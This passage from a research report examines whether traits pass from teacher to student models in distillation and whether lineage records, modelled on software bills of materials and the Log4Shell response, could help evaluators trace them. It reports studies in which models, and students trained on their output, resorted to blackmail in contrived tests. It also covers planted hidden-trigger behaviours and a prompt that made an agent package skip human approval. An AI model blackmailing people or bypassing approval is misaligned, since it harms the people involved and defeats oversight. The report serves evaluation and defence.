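Researchers also disagree about whether the effect is a by-product of adapters. Nief and colleagues concluded that it is, because transfer peaked at a medium adapter size and disappeared when they trained all the weights. Feng and colleagues found that the peak came from using the same learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, for every adapter size. When they tuned the rate for each size, transfer was strongest with the smallest adapters. Transfer was also strong when they trained all the weights on 500,000 sequences. *Subliminal Steering* (2026),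 which used a steered teacher instead of an instructed one, also found that transfer didn't require adapters.

Feng and colleagues think that a simple trait is an easy way for the student to fit the teacher's data, so anything that favours simple changes to the student strengthens transfer. Small adapters do this, and so do penalties on large changes to the weights, which developers might expect to protect the student. More data also strengthens transfer if the examples are new. Students with larger adapters acquired less of the trait from 10,000 sequences seen 40 times than from 25,800 different sequences seen twice. The same dataset could therefore be nearly harmless to one developer's model and pass on a strong bias to another's, and developers could not tell which from a record that named the dataset and teacher.

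*Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* reports a method that limits the student's movement in the direction of a particular trait. The method suppressed transfer of the trait while preserving performance on the intended task. A developer would presumably need to know which trait to guard against, and a record of the teacher's known problems could help identify it.

### Traits that nobody planted

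In all these experiments, researchers chose a trait and gave it to the teacher. Dubiński and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't established how much this matters in commercial practice, where datasets are larger and more varied and may include material related to the trait. They suspect that such material could strengthen transfer but did not test this.

Student models visibly imitate their teachers in practice. *Agent trajectories as programs* (2026) compared the coding model SWE-agent-LM-32B with its teacher, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and found that the student had inherited all of the teacher's action types. However, those actions were visible in the training data.

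Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* examined two Gemini models that had gone through pretraining and supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on example answers, but no later stages. On safety tests, they closely resembled the finished products. The researchers caution against assuming the same of other companies' models, but at least for Gemini, the origin of the example answers could matter a great deal.

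A follow-up, Google DeepMind's *Why Do Naive SFT Filters for Safety Properties Fail*, looked at undesirable traits that Gemini already had, including doubting that the year was really 2026 and resorting to blackmail in a contrived test. The researchers fine-tuned the pretrained version of Gemini 3 Flash on 10,000 prompts from Olmo, an open model project. The student showed both traits when Gemini 3.1 Pro had written the answers, but largely didn't when trained on Olmo's original answers to the same prompts. A third trait, expressing distress after repeated criticism, did not depend much on which model wrote the answers.

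The researchers then tried to remove the cause. Deleting the 734 prompts where an answer mentioned a date had almost no effect on the date confusion, and deleting the 540 that involved role-play had almost no effect on blackmail. Keeping those prompts but replacing Gemini's answers with Olmo's removed each trait. The researchers don't know exactly which features of the remaining answers pass the traits on. They doubt this is subliminal learning in the strict sense, because the two Gemini models started from different weights, and the student blackmailed more often than its teacher.

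Conmy (2026), in *Open Distillation of Hereditary Traits*, found something similar with open-weight models. A Qwen model denied many documented facts about subjects politically sensitive in China. Conmy had it answer 20,000 general prompts, removed the four examples that a filter flagged as sensitive, and trained a small Llama model on the rest. The Llama model then denied about 35% of the documented facts, up from about 1% before training. Later work suggests that general political content in the answers may be responsible, in which case a better filter might catch it.

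These experiments used ordinary prompts and traits that the teachers already had, so they are closer to commercial distillation than the owl experiment was. However, the training runs were small, and the researchers chose traits because a teacher showed them. The experiments don't measure how often companies' models inherit traits that nobody is looking for. Developers still have a practical reason to record which model wrote each answer, because replacing a teacher's answers on the relevant prompts worked much better than deleting them.

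## How far inherited traits depend on shared ancestry

Suppose a teacher model favours one manufacturer's drugs, as in the earlier example, and an evaluator has lineage records for a thousand students trained on its output. If a student can pick up the bias only when it starts from the same weights as the teacher, the evaluator can rule out most of the students, but must first learn which base model the teacher and each student started from. If any student can pick up the bias, knowing that they were all trained on this teacher's output is enough reason to test them all.

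Cloud and colleagues' original experiments suggested that a shared base model was more or less necessary for a student to inherit traits, because numbers generated by one model had little effect on students built on another. Later work suggests that how much a shared base matters depends on the kind of output the student learns from.

### Varying what two models share

Two copies of the same base model share their initial random weights, their training text, the order of that text, and their design. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* separated these factors using small research models. Some versions of Pythia-160M, which has 160 million weights, share initial weights and training text but not the order of the text, while others differ in both initial weights and text order. The OLMo models in the study have about a billion weights and come in versions trained on different collections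 of text.

Even here, the published ancestry was wrong for one set of Pythia variants. They were supposed to have different starting weights, but the researchers found that they didn't and had to train two replacements.

These models continue text rather than answer questions, so the researchers gave them openings such as "My favorite animal is the" and recorded the probability that the target animal came next. They fine-tuned teachers to prefer an animal, then trained students on 10,000 number sequences from each teacher. They trained control students on numbers generated by the teacher's model before fine-tuning. For most pairs of models, they tried ten versions of the teacher and at least 30 combinations of student training settings.

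An average over all those runs could hide a few successes, so the researchers counted "exceedances", meaning students that gave the target animal a higher probability than every control student for the same model pair and animal. If the highest control gives "dog" 2%, a student at 2.1% counts, but one at 1.9% doesn't, even if the control with its own training settings gave only 0.5%. The researchers then shuffled the labels 20,000 times to see how many exceedances would turn up by chance. The chance column in the table below shows the exceedance rate, as a share of runs, that only 5% of the shuffles surpassed.

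| What teacher and student shared | Runs beating every control | Chance limit | Median gain in those runs (points) | Largest gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia: same model | 97% | 4% | 35.3 | 98.9 |
| Pythia: starting weights, different data order | 47% | 3% | 6.0 | 85.7 |
| Pythia: data order, different starting weights | 16% | 4% | 1.9 | 29.2 |
| Pythia: neither | 19% | 2% | 0.8 | 61.1 |
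| OLMo: same model | 86% | 6% | 9.6 | 50.2 |
| OLMo: starting weights, different text | 37% | 5% | 2.1 | 13.5 |
| OLMo: text, different starting weights | 48% | 6% | 3.4 | 14.1 |
| OLMo: neither | 37% | 5% | 2.5 | 12.2 |
| Pythia models of different sizes | 18% | 4% | 1.9 | 44.8 |
| Pythia and OLMo | 14% | 4% | 2.5 | 18.9 |

Every row is well above chance, so transfer doesn't require any of these shared properties. But the median gains cover only the runs that beat every control. Between Pythia and OLMo, only 14% of students did so, and their median gain was 2.5 percentage points. When teacher and student were the same Pythia model, nearly every student did, and the median gain was 14 times as large.

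Transfer also depends on the trait. Between Pythia models with the same starting weights but a different data order, the median gain was 10.4 points for dogs and 0.4 for pigs. More than half of the runs in this group involved dogs, which raises its overall figure. Comparisons matched by animal still show stronger transfer in Pythia when the starting weights are the same. In OLMo, sharing starting weights made no detectable difference unless the two models were otherwise identical. The safest inference from a record is therefore that two models built on exactly the same base are a strong match, while looser relationships are unreliable indicators of transfer.

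### When the student learns from probabilities

Ancestry mattered much less when the student wrote the text and learned from the teacher's probabilities for each token. Among ten versions of Pythia-160M, every student favoured the teacher's animal more than its control did, and students built on the teacher's own base had no consistent advantage. The researchers then tried 30 pairs of different models, including pairs from different families whose vocabularies largely matched, and the preference transferred in 26. In 13 of the 30, the student picked up more of the preference from the other model than from a teacher built on the student's own base.

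This differs somewhat from learning from numbers, because the teacher's probabilities included a value for "bear" at every position, even though the training text mentioned no animals. When the researchers used only the teacher's ten most likely tokens and also removed animal names from the comparison, almost nothing passed from Pythia-160M to the larger Pythia-410M, though some of the preference still passed between copies of the same model. Much of the transfer between different models may therefore be fairly direct teaching that a reader of the text can't see. An evaluator would still have the same reason to want to know which model was the teacher.

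### Teaching and acquiring are separate abilities

The researchers also saved 13 versions, or checkpoints, of each Pythia model from the later part of its pretraining, and trained a student for every combination of teacher checkpoint and student checkpoint. If *M* is the amount of transfer, a simple product describes most of the results:

*M* ≈ *a* × *b*

where *a* depends only on the teacher checkpoint and *b* only on the student checkpoint. Doubling *a* doubles the transfer to every student, and if either number is close to zero, almost nothing transfers. The product accounted for 85–97% of the variation in the Pythia grids. Adding a term for how close together the two checkpoints were raised that to 95–98%. One of the four OLMo models fitted the pattern much less well.

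Some checkpoints had a high *a* and a low *b*. The Pythia-160M checkpoint from step 85,000 taught later checkpoints more than it taught a copy of itself, and it learned little from any teacher. Finished models showed the same imbalance. When students learned from probabilities, Pythia-160M passed its preference to every larger Pythia model up to 2.8 billion weights, but acquired little from any of them. A measure of how closely two models are related has the same value in both directions, so it can't predict this imbalance, and the record has to include which model taught which.

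A developer might check whether a teacher is safe to use by training a copy of the teacher's base model on the teacher's output. If the copy barely changes, the teacher may be harmless, or the copy may be a poor learner and another company's student could still acquire the trait. The second case seems uncommon when students learn from numbers. In 85 of 87 comparisons that held the teacher's data fixed, the student built on the teacher's base showed more of the trait throughout training. In the other two, a student with a different base overtook it late in training.

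The strength of the teacher's own preference also does not fully predict how much of it students will acquire. In the experiments with probabilities, the researchers instilled the preference by training teachers on documents that mentioned the animal's popularity in passing. When the researchers moved those mentions from the end of each document to the start, teachers were about as biased, but students acquired much less of the bias. Two teachers with the same score on a behavioural test can therefore pose different risks to their students, and the teachers' own training data may partly explain the difference.

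These results all come from small models that had not yet been trained to follow instructions, and they cover only harmless preferences for animals, trees and colours. The strongest transfer between different Pythia models often appeared only after 20 passes over the same data. Few developers would train for that long, and by then the students had become worse at ordinary language. The OLMo students barely deteriorated, so the smaller gains in the OLMo rows are probably a better guide to what would happen in practice.

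### Larger models from different families

Blank and colleagues found no transfer between two instruction-following models with about seven billion weights each, Qwen2.5 and OLMo 3. They trained each model on the other's numbers for three animals, producing six students. Four of the six named the teacher's animal less often than the untrained model did, and the largest rise was 1.3 percentage points.

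They also tested models that share a name. Numbers generated by a Qwen2.5 model with seven billion weights that favored cats raised a copy's rate of answering "cat" by 65.7 points. For Qwen2.5 models of four other sizes, the change ranged from a fall of 3.7 points to a rise of 0.7. The sizes come from separate training runs, so they are effectively unrelated in this respect. A record that listed both models only as "Qwen2.5" would have led to false warnings of trait transfer in all four cases.

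This fits their steering-vector account, in which the link between a trait and the numbers is specific to each model. OLMo's vectors made it worse at predicting numbers from a Qwen teacher with the same trait. But vectors did help two OLMo 3 variants predict each other's numbers. The variants share a base, but one was trained to follow instructions and the other to reason at length. The researchers didn't train students on these numbers, but the result suggests that an evaluator should treat two derivatives of one base as close relatives even if their developers trained them for different purposes.

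Feng and colleagues found that a preference could pass weakly from Qwen to a different model family. They trained a Qwen model and a Llama model on the same million sequences from a Qwen teacher with a preference for cats. The Llama student named cats in a few percent of its answers, compared with none of 1,000 before training. The Qwen student did so in 57–80%, depending on the training settings. Each setting had only one run, but a smaller experiment with two runs per student showed the same gap. Feng and colleagues note that Schrodi and colleagues also saw some transfer through numbers between Gemma and Qwen models.

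These results don't really conflict, because a small experiment can easily miss a weak effect that a large one detects. Blank and colleagues' standard procedure uses 10,000 sequences, a hundredth of what Feng and colleagues used, and the Pythia and OLMo study included hundreds of training runs for each pair of models. For most purposes, an evaluator could treat transfer through numbers between unrelated models as real but small.

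### Ordinary text and the limits of filtering

Training on numbers is an extreme case, since developers mostly train student models on answers to real questions. Researchers have shown that traits can also pass between model families through ordinary text, and that filtering the text doesn't always prevent this.

Harmless traits pass readily between model families. *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity* (2026) trained student models built on Gemma, Llama, Qwen, Falcon and Mistral, and found that they tended to reproduce their own teacher's sentence patterns more than those of other candidate teachers.

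Less welcome traits can also pass between model families. In *Open Distillation of Hereditary Traits*, Conmy tested traits that released models already had, using students from other families. One of Google's Gemma models expresses distress when a user keeps telling it that it is wrong. A Qwen student trained on its answers to general prompts did the same, though more mildly, even after a filter removed every answer that showed any negative emotion. Conmy suspected that the student might be imitating Gemma because it had come to believe it was Gemma. Removing every answer that mentioned Gemma or Google changed what the student said about its identity, but it still expressed just as much distress.

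Results were mixed for another trait, blackmail. A newer Gemma model almost always resorted to blackmail in a contrived test in which its instructions conflicted with the company's plans. When Conmy trained Nvidia's Nemotron on Gemma's answers to general prompts, Nemotron's blackmail rate rose from about 5% to 26%. A Qwen student trained on the same teacher's answers blackmailed in at most 1% of runs. Neither student shared a base with Gemma, so a risk rating based on lineage would have been the same for both.

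Stricter filtering helped little. Conmy combined the results of several filtering passes, which removed about twice as many of the 20,000 answers, but the Qwen student's average distress score fell only from 0.68 to 0.63 on a ten-point scale. Deleting the 4% of prompts that involved role-play left Nemotron's blackmail rate at 26%, while keeping those prompts and substituting another model's answers cut it to 8.7%. Google DeepMind researchers, who had seen the same pattern with Gemini models, write that filtering this kind of data "frequently works surprisingly poorly".

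Filtering is difficult partly because a filter usually judges one example at a time, while the signal may be spread over the whole dataset. In the Pythia experiments, for example, the researchers took number sequences from an untuned model and replaced every number with a random draw, matching only how often the biased teacher began a sequence with each number. No individual sequence could contain a pattern written by the teacher, yet students still acquired 40–92% as much of the preference as they did from the teacher's real sequences. In OLMo the figure was 5–36%, so the signal there depended more on the order and context of the numbers.

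The choice of which examples to keep could also carry information. *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (2026) raises this possibility for AI agents that learn from records of another agent's work. In eight of ten conditions, the student agents showed the trait more when the filter had kept less of the data, as expected if the trait depended on which prompts survived. The pattern could easily be chance (*p* = 0.109), and the paper also suggests that the text may contain nothing for a reviewer to find. If the choice of examples does carry the trait, a reviewer could correctly approve every remaining example and still miss the problem.

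The amount a filter rejects isn't a reliable warning either. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* trained eight teachers that differed only in random seed, and all eight showed the trait fully. The filter kept 1.5% of one teacher's output and 96.5% of another's.

Better filters may still be worth having. Feng and colleagues used a different AI judge to recheck data that an earlier filter had passed. In a small experiment with one run per setting, students trained on data screened by the new judge named the teacher's favourite subject about half as often. This reduction is useful, but a developer would need some idea of what to screen for.

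### What an evaluator could predict

Shared ancestry is most useful for deciding which models to test first. Suppose 100 students are trained on numbers generated by a biased Pythia teacher. Ten share the teacher's base, and the other 90 have different starting weights and a different data order. At the rates in the table, about 10 of the related students and 17 of the unrelated ones would beat every control. An evaluator who tested only the related students would miss 17 of those 27. But half of the 17 would have gained 0.8 points or less, while the typical related student would have gained about 35. Testing only the 10 related students would therefore find most of the serious cases with a tenth of the testing.

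A confirmed match also lets the evaluator use a method that requires teacher and student to have the same base. In *Defence against the dark arts of distillation*, Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026) describe how to find an inherited trait without knowing what it is. They compare the weight changes caused by several datasets from one teacher. What the student learns about each task varies across datasets, but the trait pushes the weights in a consistent direction. Amplifying that direction makes the trait obvious, and removing it suppresses the trait with almost no effect on the student's other work. They tested this on animal preferences, which are simpler than most traits that would worry a regulator.

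Some matches will be false alarms. Feng and colleagues' fully fine-tuned student, for example, had the same base as its teacher but barely picked up the preference for cats. Rare behaviours may fail to pass through text. In *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (2026), teachers refused requests almost every time a hidden trigger appeared. Students trained on the teachers' text inherited little of this, but students trained on their probabilities could inherit much more. Behaviour related to benchmark tests passed on by either route, even through numbers. An evaluator looking for a hidden trigger would therefore want to know whether the student learned from text or from probabilities.

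The worse mistake would be to assume that a student did not inherit its teacher's traits because their bases differ. That assumption would be reasonable if the student had trained only on numbers, but it would have been wrong for the Nemotron student that learned to blackmail and for most of the small models that learned from another family's probabilities. When a student has trained on ordinary answers or probabilities, an evaluator should therefore treat the teacher's identity as relevant, whatever the student's base.

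Being many generations removed from the original teacher also offers little reassurance when the base model stays the same. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* estimates that each doubling of the number of generations reduces the internal trace of a trait by only about 7%. On that trend, the thirtieth student would retain 51% of the original teacher's signal and the hundredth 45%. The estimate extrapolates from one harmless trait in one Qwen model, and every student restarted from the same base, so it provides little evidence about chains in which developers switch bases.

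## What bills of materials have done for software security

Evaluators must be able to look up models' ancestry before they can use it to choose which ones to test. Most of the evidence on whether such lookups work comes from software. The best-documented test came in December 2021, when companies searched their own systems for a logging package that contained the Log4Shell flaw. The US government had published its first minimum elements for software bills of materials (SBOMs) five months earlier.

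### Log4Shell

Log4j is a free package that Java programs use to record events, such as sign-ins and errors, in a log. In 2013 its volunteer developers accepted a feature that let a log entry contain a reference to information stored elsewhere, which Log4j would fetch without properly checking where the reference pointed. An attacker could type a reference to their own computer into any field the program logged, such as the name on a sign-in form, and Log4j would fetch code from that computer and run it.

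The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the December 2021 Log4j Event* (2022), by a panel of US officials and company experts, describes the response to a flaw in Log4j. An engineer at Alibaba Cloud privately reported the flaw on 24 November to the Apache Software Foundation, which supports Log4j. Somebody else made the flaw public before a repaired version was generally available. Companies then had to find their copies of Log4j. Nobody had a list of its users, because anyone could download it and many companies had it only as part of other software. One federal department spent 33,000 hours on its response, about 16 years of full-time work for one person.

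Google (2021) found that the Log4j flaw affected over 17,000 packages in Maven Central, the main public library of Java packages. That was about 4% of the library, while a typical security advisory affects less than 0.1%. Google's first count was higher, at 35,863 packages or over 8%, because it included packages that used only a companion to Log4j that turned out to be harmless.

Most of these packages contained Log4j indirectly. In Google's first count, about 7,000 depended on it directly, but in more than 80% of the packages it was more than one level down. Most had it five levels down, and some had it nine.

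Depth slowed the repair because maintainers often had to wait for one another. Suppose a program has Log4j five levels down, with four packages in between. The maintainer of the deepest of the four has to release a version that uses the repaired Log4j, then the next maintainer has to adopt that version, and so on up the chain. If each maintainer takes a week, and the program's developers take another, the repaired program is ready after five weeks. If one of the maintainers has abandoned a package, the developers may wait indefinitely.

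Java's conventions made the problem worse. Java developers usually specify an exact version of each package, so a fix doesn't reach their software until someone changes the version number. Developers who use npm, the main registry of JavaScript packages, often accept any version within a range, so they get a fix the next time they build their software, along with any new bugs it contains.

When different parts of a Java program request different versions of Log4j, the build software uses the request that appears earliest in the dependency graph. A developer who knows about an old copy deep in the program can therefore often override it by requesting the fixed version directly. This is a good reason for a bill of materials to list indirect dependencies as well as direct ones.

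Google could trace all this without SBOMs because packages in Maven Central publicly declare their dependencies. Buyers of finished commercial products usually have no such declarations. Even in Maven Central, the declarations were incomplete. *Log4j Vulnerability Alert*, from JFrog, which makes scanning tools, reports that searching declared dependencies missed some copies of Log4j code inside Java packages. An SBOM compiled only from those declarations would miss the same copies.

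### Looking up a flaw with an SBOM and VEX

A customer can search SBOMs for every product that contains a flawed component, but some of the matches will be false alarms. NTIA gives the example of a product that never loads the affected code. Suppliers can use VEX, the companion format to the SBOM, to tell customers which products the flaw actually affects.

CISA's *Minimum Requirements for Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange (VEX)* (2023) requires each VEX statement to give one of four statuses for one vulnerability in one or more products.

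| Status | Meaning | What the author must add |
|---|---|---|
| Not affected | Customers need to do nothing about this flaw | A standard justification or a written explanation |
| Affected | Customers should act | What they should do |
| Fixed | These versions contain a repair | Nothing |
| Under investigation | The author doesn't know yet | Nothing, though the status should change later |

The five standard justifications for "not affected" are that the product doesn't contain the component, that it contains the component without the flawed code, that it never runs that code, that an attacker can't control the code, or that built-in protections block the attack.

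Take the clinic from the earlier example, and suppose it runs 200 programs and holds a complete SBOM for each. Researchers discover that a malicious compressed file can take over any program that opens it with a version of `unzip-lib` older than 2.4.3. The clinic's security team does the following:

1. It searches the SBOMs for `unzip-lib` with a version number below 2.4.3. Three programs match: `booking`, the payroll program and the X-ray viewer.
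2. It looks for VEX statements about this flaw in those three products.
3. The supplier of `booking` has marked the clinic's version "affected" and recommends an upgrade to the next version, which it has marked "fixed". The payroll supplier has marked its program "not affected", because the program only creates compressed files and never runs the code that opens them. The X-ray viewer is "under investigation".
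4. The team upgrades `booking`, leaves payroll alone, and disconnects the viewer from the internet until its supplier reports back.

The team has ruled out 197 programs without contacting anyone. But if a supplier had left `unzip-lib` out of an SBOM, the team would have wrongly ruled out that supplier's program. The team also has to trust the payroll supplier's analysis, because a VEX statement is only an assertion by its author. If the supplier had issued no statement, the team could not have assumed that the payroll program was safe, since CISA's rules set no default status.

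### Who used SBOMs to find Log4j

The Cyber Safety Review Board gathered evidence from nearly 80 organisations and individuals. It spoke with groups representing organisations that already used SBOMs, and none reported having used them to find vulnerable copies of Log4j. The board blamed inconsistent fields and missing version numbers, which made it hard for customers to automate a search. Given how new the minimum elements were, this mostly shows that SBOMs weren't ready in 2021, but it also means that the Log4j incident, which people often cite in favour of SBOMs, provides no direct evidence that they work.

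The indirect evidence is better. The organisations that responded most effectively already knew where they used Log4j, and few others could respond as quickly. Israel's cybersecurity agency combined vulnerability scans with a detailed database of systems and data from internet providers. It saw about three million attempts to exploit the flaw and quickly dealt with the successful ones. An SBOM is one way to build such an inventory. But the organisations that did well also had skilled staff and established procedures, and the Israeli agency gave much of the credit to having the right people and resources. It is therefore hard to tell how much the inventory contributed.

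The federal department's 33,000 hours are also a poor measure of the time SBOMs could have saved, because the Board doesn't separate the hours spent searching for Log4j from those spent repairing it. An SBOM would have shortened only the search. Some teams also had to patch the same systems repeatedly, because Apache released several upgrades as researchers found further flaws.

### The American mandates and their withdrawal

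The first minimum elements for an SBOM came from Executive Order 14028, President Biden's May 2021 order on cybersecurity (Federal Register, 2021). The order also directed NIST, the US standards agency, to issue guidance on secure software, which had to cover giving purchasers an SBOM for each product, either directly or on a public website. It started work on contract language that would oblige federal suppliers to meet the resulting requirements.

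The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) adopted a narrower requirement in September 2022. Its memo *Enhancing the Security of the Software Supply Chain* (M-22-18) told federal agencies to obtain a signed form from each software producer, attesting that it followed secure development practices, before using its product. A producer that couldn't attest to a practice could instead document how it limited the risk and submit a plan to correct the shortfall. An agency could also choose to ask for an SBOM, depending on how critical the software was.

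The main federal mandate therefore covered how companies made software, not what the software contained. A security team can't use a signed promise about development practices to find out which products contain Log4j.

Even this requirement took effect unevenly. OMB's original schedule gave agencies a year to collect the forms. But the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) notes that the procurement rules placed no formal duty on suppliers, and that CISA, which published the form, had no official role in collecting completed forms or checking them for completeness. The US Department of Veterans Affairs told suppliers they didn't need to send evidence until it notified them, because it was waiting for a procurement rule.

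In January 2025, President Biden issued another order to strengthen the system. The order (Federal Register, 2025) acknowledges that insecure software remained a challenge and that some suppliers had committed to good practices without fixing well-known flaws. President Trump dropped the stronger attestation rules in June 2025.

OMB withdrew the whole requirement on 23 January 2026. In *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security* (2026), OMB director Russell Vought called the old system "unproven and burdensome" and wrote that it had put compliance ahead of real investment in security. He also objected that it had kept agencies from developing requirements suited to their own needs and had neglected insecure hardware. Inside Government Contracts' *OMB Rescinds the Common Form Secure Software Attestation Requirement* (2026) describes the change as a move away from using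 one approach for every agency.

The withdrawal changed little for SBOMs, which were already optional under M-22-18 and remained so. The new memo directs agencies to keep a complete inventory of their software and hardware. It suggests contracts that require suppliers to provide a current SBOM on request, which for a cloud service should describe the software actually running. Agencies can still use the old form. If each agency writes its own questions instead, a supplier with many federal customers could have more paperwork than before.

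Opponents of a lineage mandate can fairly cite the withdrawal as a warning about signed assurances that nobody checks. The withdrawal is weaker evidence against component lists, because the government never required them across all agencies.

### Medical devices and the EU

The clearest binding SBOM requirement in the US is for medical devices. Congress added section 524B to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act in December 2022, and it took effect in March 2023. Companies seeking Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approval or clearance for a device that contains software and can connect to the internet must submit an SBOM covering its commercial, open-source and off-the-shelf components, and must have a plan for finding and fixing flaws after the device goes on sale. The FDA can keep a product off the market, which gives it much more power over suppliers than an agency had when it collected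 forms.

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) will apply to far more products, including smartwatches, baby monitors and ordinary computer programs. Manufacturers will have to identify and document the components and flaws in their products, partly by drawing up an SBOM. The text on cyberresilienceact.eu requires the SBOM to use a common machine-readable format and cover "at the very least the top-level dependencies".

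That minimum would have been little help with Log4Shell. If every affected package in Google's first count had come with an SBOM listing only its direct dependencies, about a fifth of the SBOMs would have named Log4j. A customer could have found the rest by following the chain of dependencies, but only with an SBOM for each package along the way. The EU's public training summaries for AI models have the same weakness because they name only direct ancestors.

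The Act entered into force on 10 December 2024 but applies in stages, according to EU Monitor's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024). The duty to report flaws and incidents began on 11 September 2026. The SBOM duty begins on 11 December 2027, along with most of the other rules, so it can't yet provide evidence of how well a broad mandate works.

The Brussels Times' *EU mandates rapid disclosure of cyber vulnerabilities in digital products* (2026) sets out the reporting deadlines. A manufacturer that learns attackers are exploiting a flaw in its product must send a warning within 24 hours, a full notification within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of a repair or other remedy becoming available.

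Manufacturers will find those deadlines hard to meet if they don't know what is in their products. *In just 20 days, manufacturers face EU’s new vulnerability reporting mandates* (The IT Nerd, 2026) quotes Doc McConnell, a former CISA official, as saying that many companies still lacked accurate software inventories across their product lines. McConnell gave no figures and works for Finite State, which sells help with the new rules. If McConnell is right, many companies haven't built accurate inventories voluntarily, even five years after the first minimum elements were published.

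### What changed in the 2026 minimum elements

On 29 July 2026, CISA, the National Security Agency, the FBI and 15 agencies from other countries replaced the 2021 minimum elements for a software bill of materials. The new version is more demanding but not legally binding.

| Subject | 2021 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Data fields | 7 | 17 |
| Depth | At least the direct dependencies | All components, including transitive dependencies |
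| Missing information | Mark it as unknown | State whether it is unknown or deliberately withheld |
| Mistakes | Customers should tolerate honest ones | Authors should correct them promptly, and customers may take them into account |
| Origin of a component | Its supplier | Its producer, because "supplier" could also mean a distributor |
| Common formats | SPDX, CycloneDX and SWID tags | SPDX and CycloneDX |

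Seven of the ten new fields describe the SBOM itself. They cover its version, its author's digital signature, the name and version of its format, the name and version of the software that generated it, and the stage at which its author made it. The stage matters because a list made from source code can differ from one made by analysing the finished program. The other three are the component's licence, its fingerprint, and the method used to calculate the fingerprint.

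The change in depth matters most for an event like Log4Shell. CISA and its partners now want customers to be able to conclude that a new flaw doesn't affect a product if the SBOM doesn't list the flawed component. Customers can't safely conclude this from a list that covers only direct dependencies.

Under the 2021 wording, a supplier could describe a gap as unknown without saying whether it lacked the information or was withholding it. The 2026 version separates the two and lets customers treat an SBOM as incomplete if its author withholds essential component data. This distinction is relevant to AI models because a developer may know which teacher model it used but decline to name it.

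Cloud software may change so often that sending out a new SBOM each time would overwhelm both providers and customers. A signature can show who made an SBOM and that nobody has altered it since, but not that the list is complete. CISA and its partners leave measures of completeness and accuracy out of the minimum elements, but suggest that customers look for unlisted components by analysing the finished program or checking public code repositories.

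### Whether SBOMs are complete, accurate and used

CISA and its partners write that SBOM data has improved so much since 2021 that customers can expect it to be accurate, but they don't give an error rate. In *On the Correctness of Metadata-Based SBOM Generation*, Yu, Song and colleagues (2024) ran four popular SBOM generators on 7,876 open-source projects. The generators produced inconsistent lists, and all four left out dependencies. The researchers also showed that an attacker could hide a package by exploiting differences in how the generators read a project's files.

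These differences affect security work. In *Impacts of Software Bill of Materials (SBOM) Generation on Vulnerability Detection*, O'Donoghue, Boles and colleagues (2024) generated SBOMs for 2,313 Docker images, which package a program with everything it needs to run. Scanners reported widely different numbers of flaws depending on which tool had generated the SBOM. A company could therefore follow the procedure correctly and still miss a flaw because of the tool its supplier used.

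Both studies predate the 2026 minimum elements, and the generators may have improved. The studies also tested software that anyone can inspect. Customers of a closed product have fewer ways to notice an omission from its bill of materials, and outsiders would have the same difficulty with the lineage record of a model whose weights and data are private.

There is less evidence on how customers use the SBOMs they receive. Xia, Bi and colleagues (2023) interviewed 17 practitioners and surveyed another 65 for *An Empirical Study on Software Bill of Materials*, and found limited adoption and immature tools. Their study describes the early years of SBOM adoption, and neither it nor the Log4j review shows how many customers now search SBOMs when a new flaw appears. Counting the SBOMs that suppliers produce wouldn't show this either, since customers may never open them.

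### Paperwork, better tools and safer software

Critics of the mandates, including OMB in its 2026 memo, argue that the money companies spent proving compliance could have gone to security. The memo gives no figures on costs or results to support this. Stronger evidence comes from how the attestation system worked in practice, since companies could sign a form that CISA had no duty to check and that at least one large department wasn't collecting.

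Defenders reply that without government attention, companies would have been slower to develop tools and shared expectations. Suppliers and customers have largely settled on two formats. CISA and its partners say better tools have made it practical to list transitive dependencies. Germany, India and Japan have issued their own guidance, and the EU has passed a law requiring SBOMs. This is good evidence that SBOMs have spread and that agencies agree more about what they should contain. It isn't clear how much of the progress came from mandates, since many of the tools and standards grew out of voluntary work.

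Neither side has shown how SBOMs have affected security. CISA and its partners state that an organisation with SBOMs can respond to a new flaw much faster than one without, but they give no measurements. A team with a complete, searchable list of components should find an affected one faster than a team that has to email its suppliers, but faster searches may not lead to faster repairs. The dependencies of packages in Maven Central were already public when Log4Shell appeared, yet ten days later only 25% of the affected packages in Google's corrected count had a repaired version.

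Showing that SBOMs prevent attacks would also be difficult. The Cyber Safety Review Board found that attackers had exploited Log4j less than many experts expected, and it knew of no significant attacks on critical infrastructure through the flaw, though it expected vulnerable copies to remain in use for a decade or longer. It couldn't find an authoritative source on how often attacks had succeeded, because reporting was mostly voluntary and many organisations didn't collect the information. Without that baseline, nobody can calculate how much harm better SBOMs would have prevented.

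The EU's reporting rules could provide some of the missing data. Regulators are now receiving dated reports of exploited flaws, 15 months before the SBOM duty begins in December 2027. They could compare how long manufacturers take to release a fix before and after that date, and check whether those with more complete SBOMs improve the most. Comparing manufacturers would be especially useful because many other security duties begin on the same day and could also speed up fixes.

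## Whether a flaw in one model can be traced and fixed in its descendants

The clinic in the earlier example could act on its list of components because researchers had identified the flawed versions of `unzip-lib` and its developers had released a repaired one. Suppose the clinic's note-writing program uses a fine-tune of the base model that, in another earlier example, reveals patients' details when a prompt contains a certain phrase. The clinic could learn from a lineage record that it may have a problem. To act, it would also need to know whether the fine-tune has the same flaw and whether anyone can repair it.

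### Naming the flaw

Security teams identify software flaws by their numbers in a public catalogue called Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), which the non-profit MITRE maintains with backing from CISA. The GCVE database, for example, lists CVE-2026-78379, a flaw in an Amazon package that lets AI agents run code. A malicious prompt could make the package skip human approval of the code. Users can fix this by upgrading to version 0.8.5 or later.

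That flaw is in the software around a model. Flaws in how a model behaves rarely get a CVE number. OpenAI (2025) assigns CVE numbers for its own products, but not for hallucinations or jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safeguards. A working group told the CVE Board (2025) that most issues arise in applications of AI models, not the models themselves. Maugeri (2025), in *AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs*, used AI agents to sort about 128,000 CVE records from 2021 to 2025. The agents classified 0.52% of them, fewer than 700, as attacks on AI itself, and another 1.05% as ordinary flaws in AI software.

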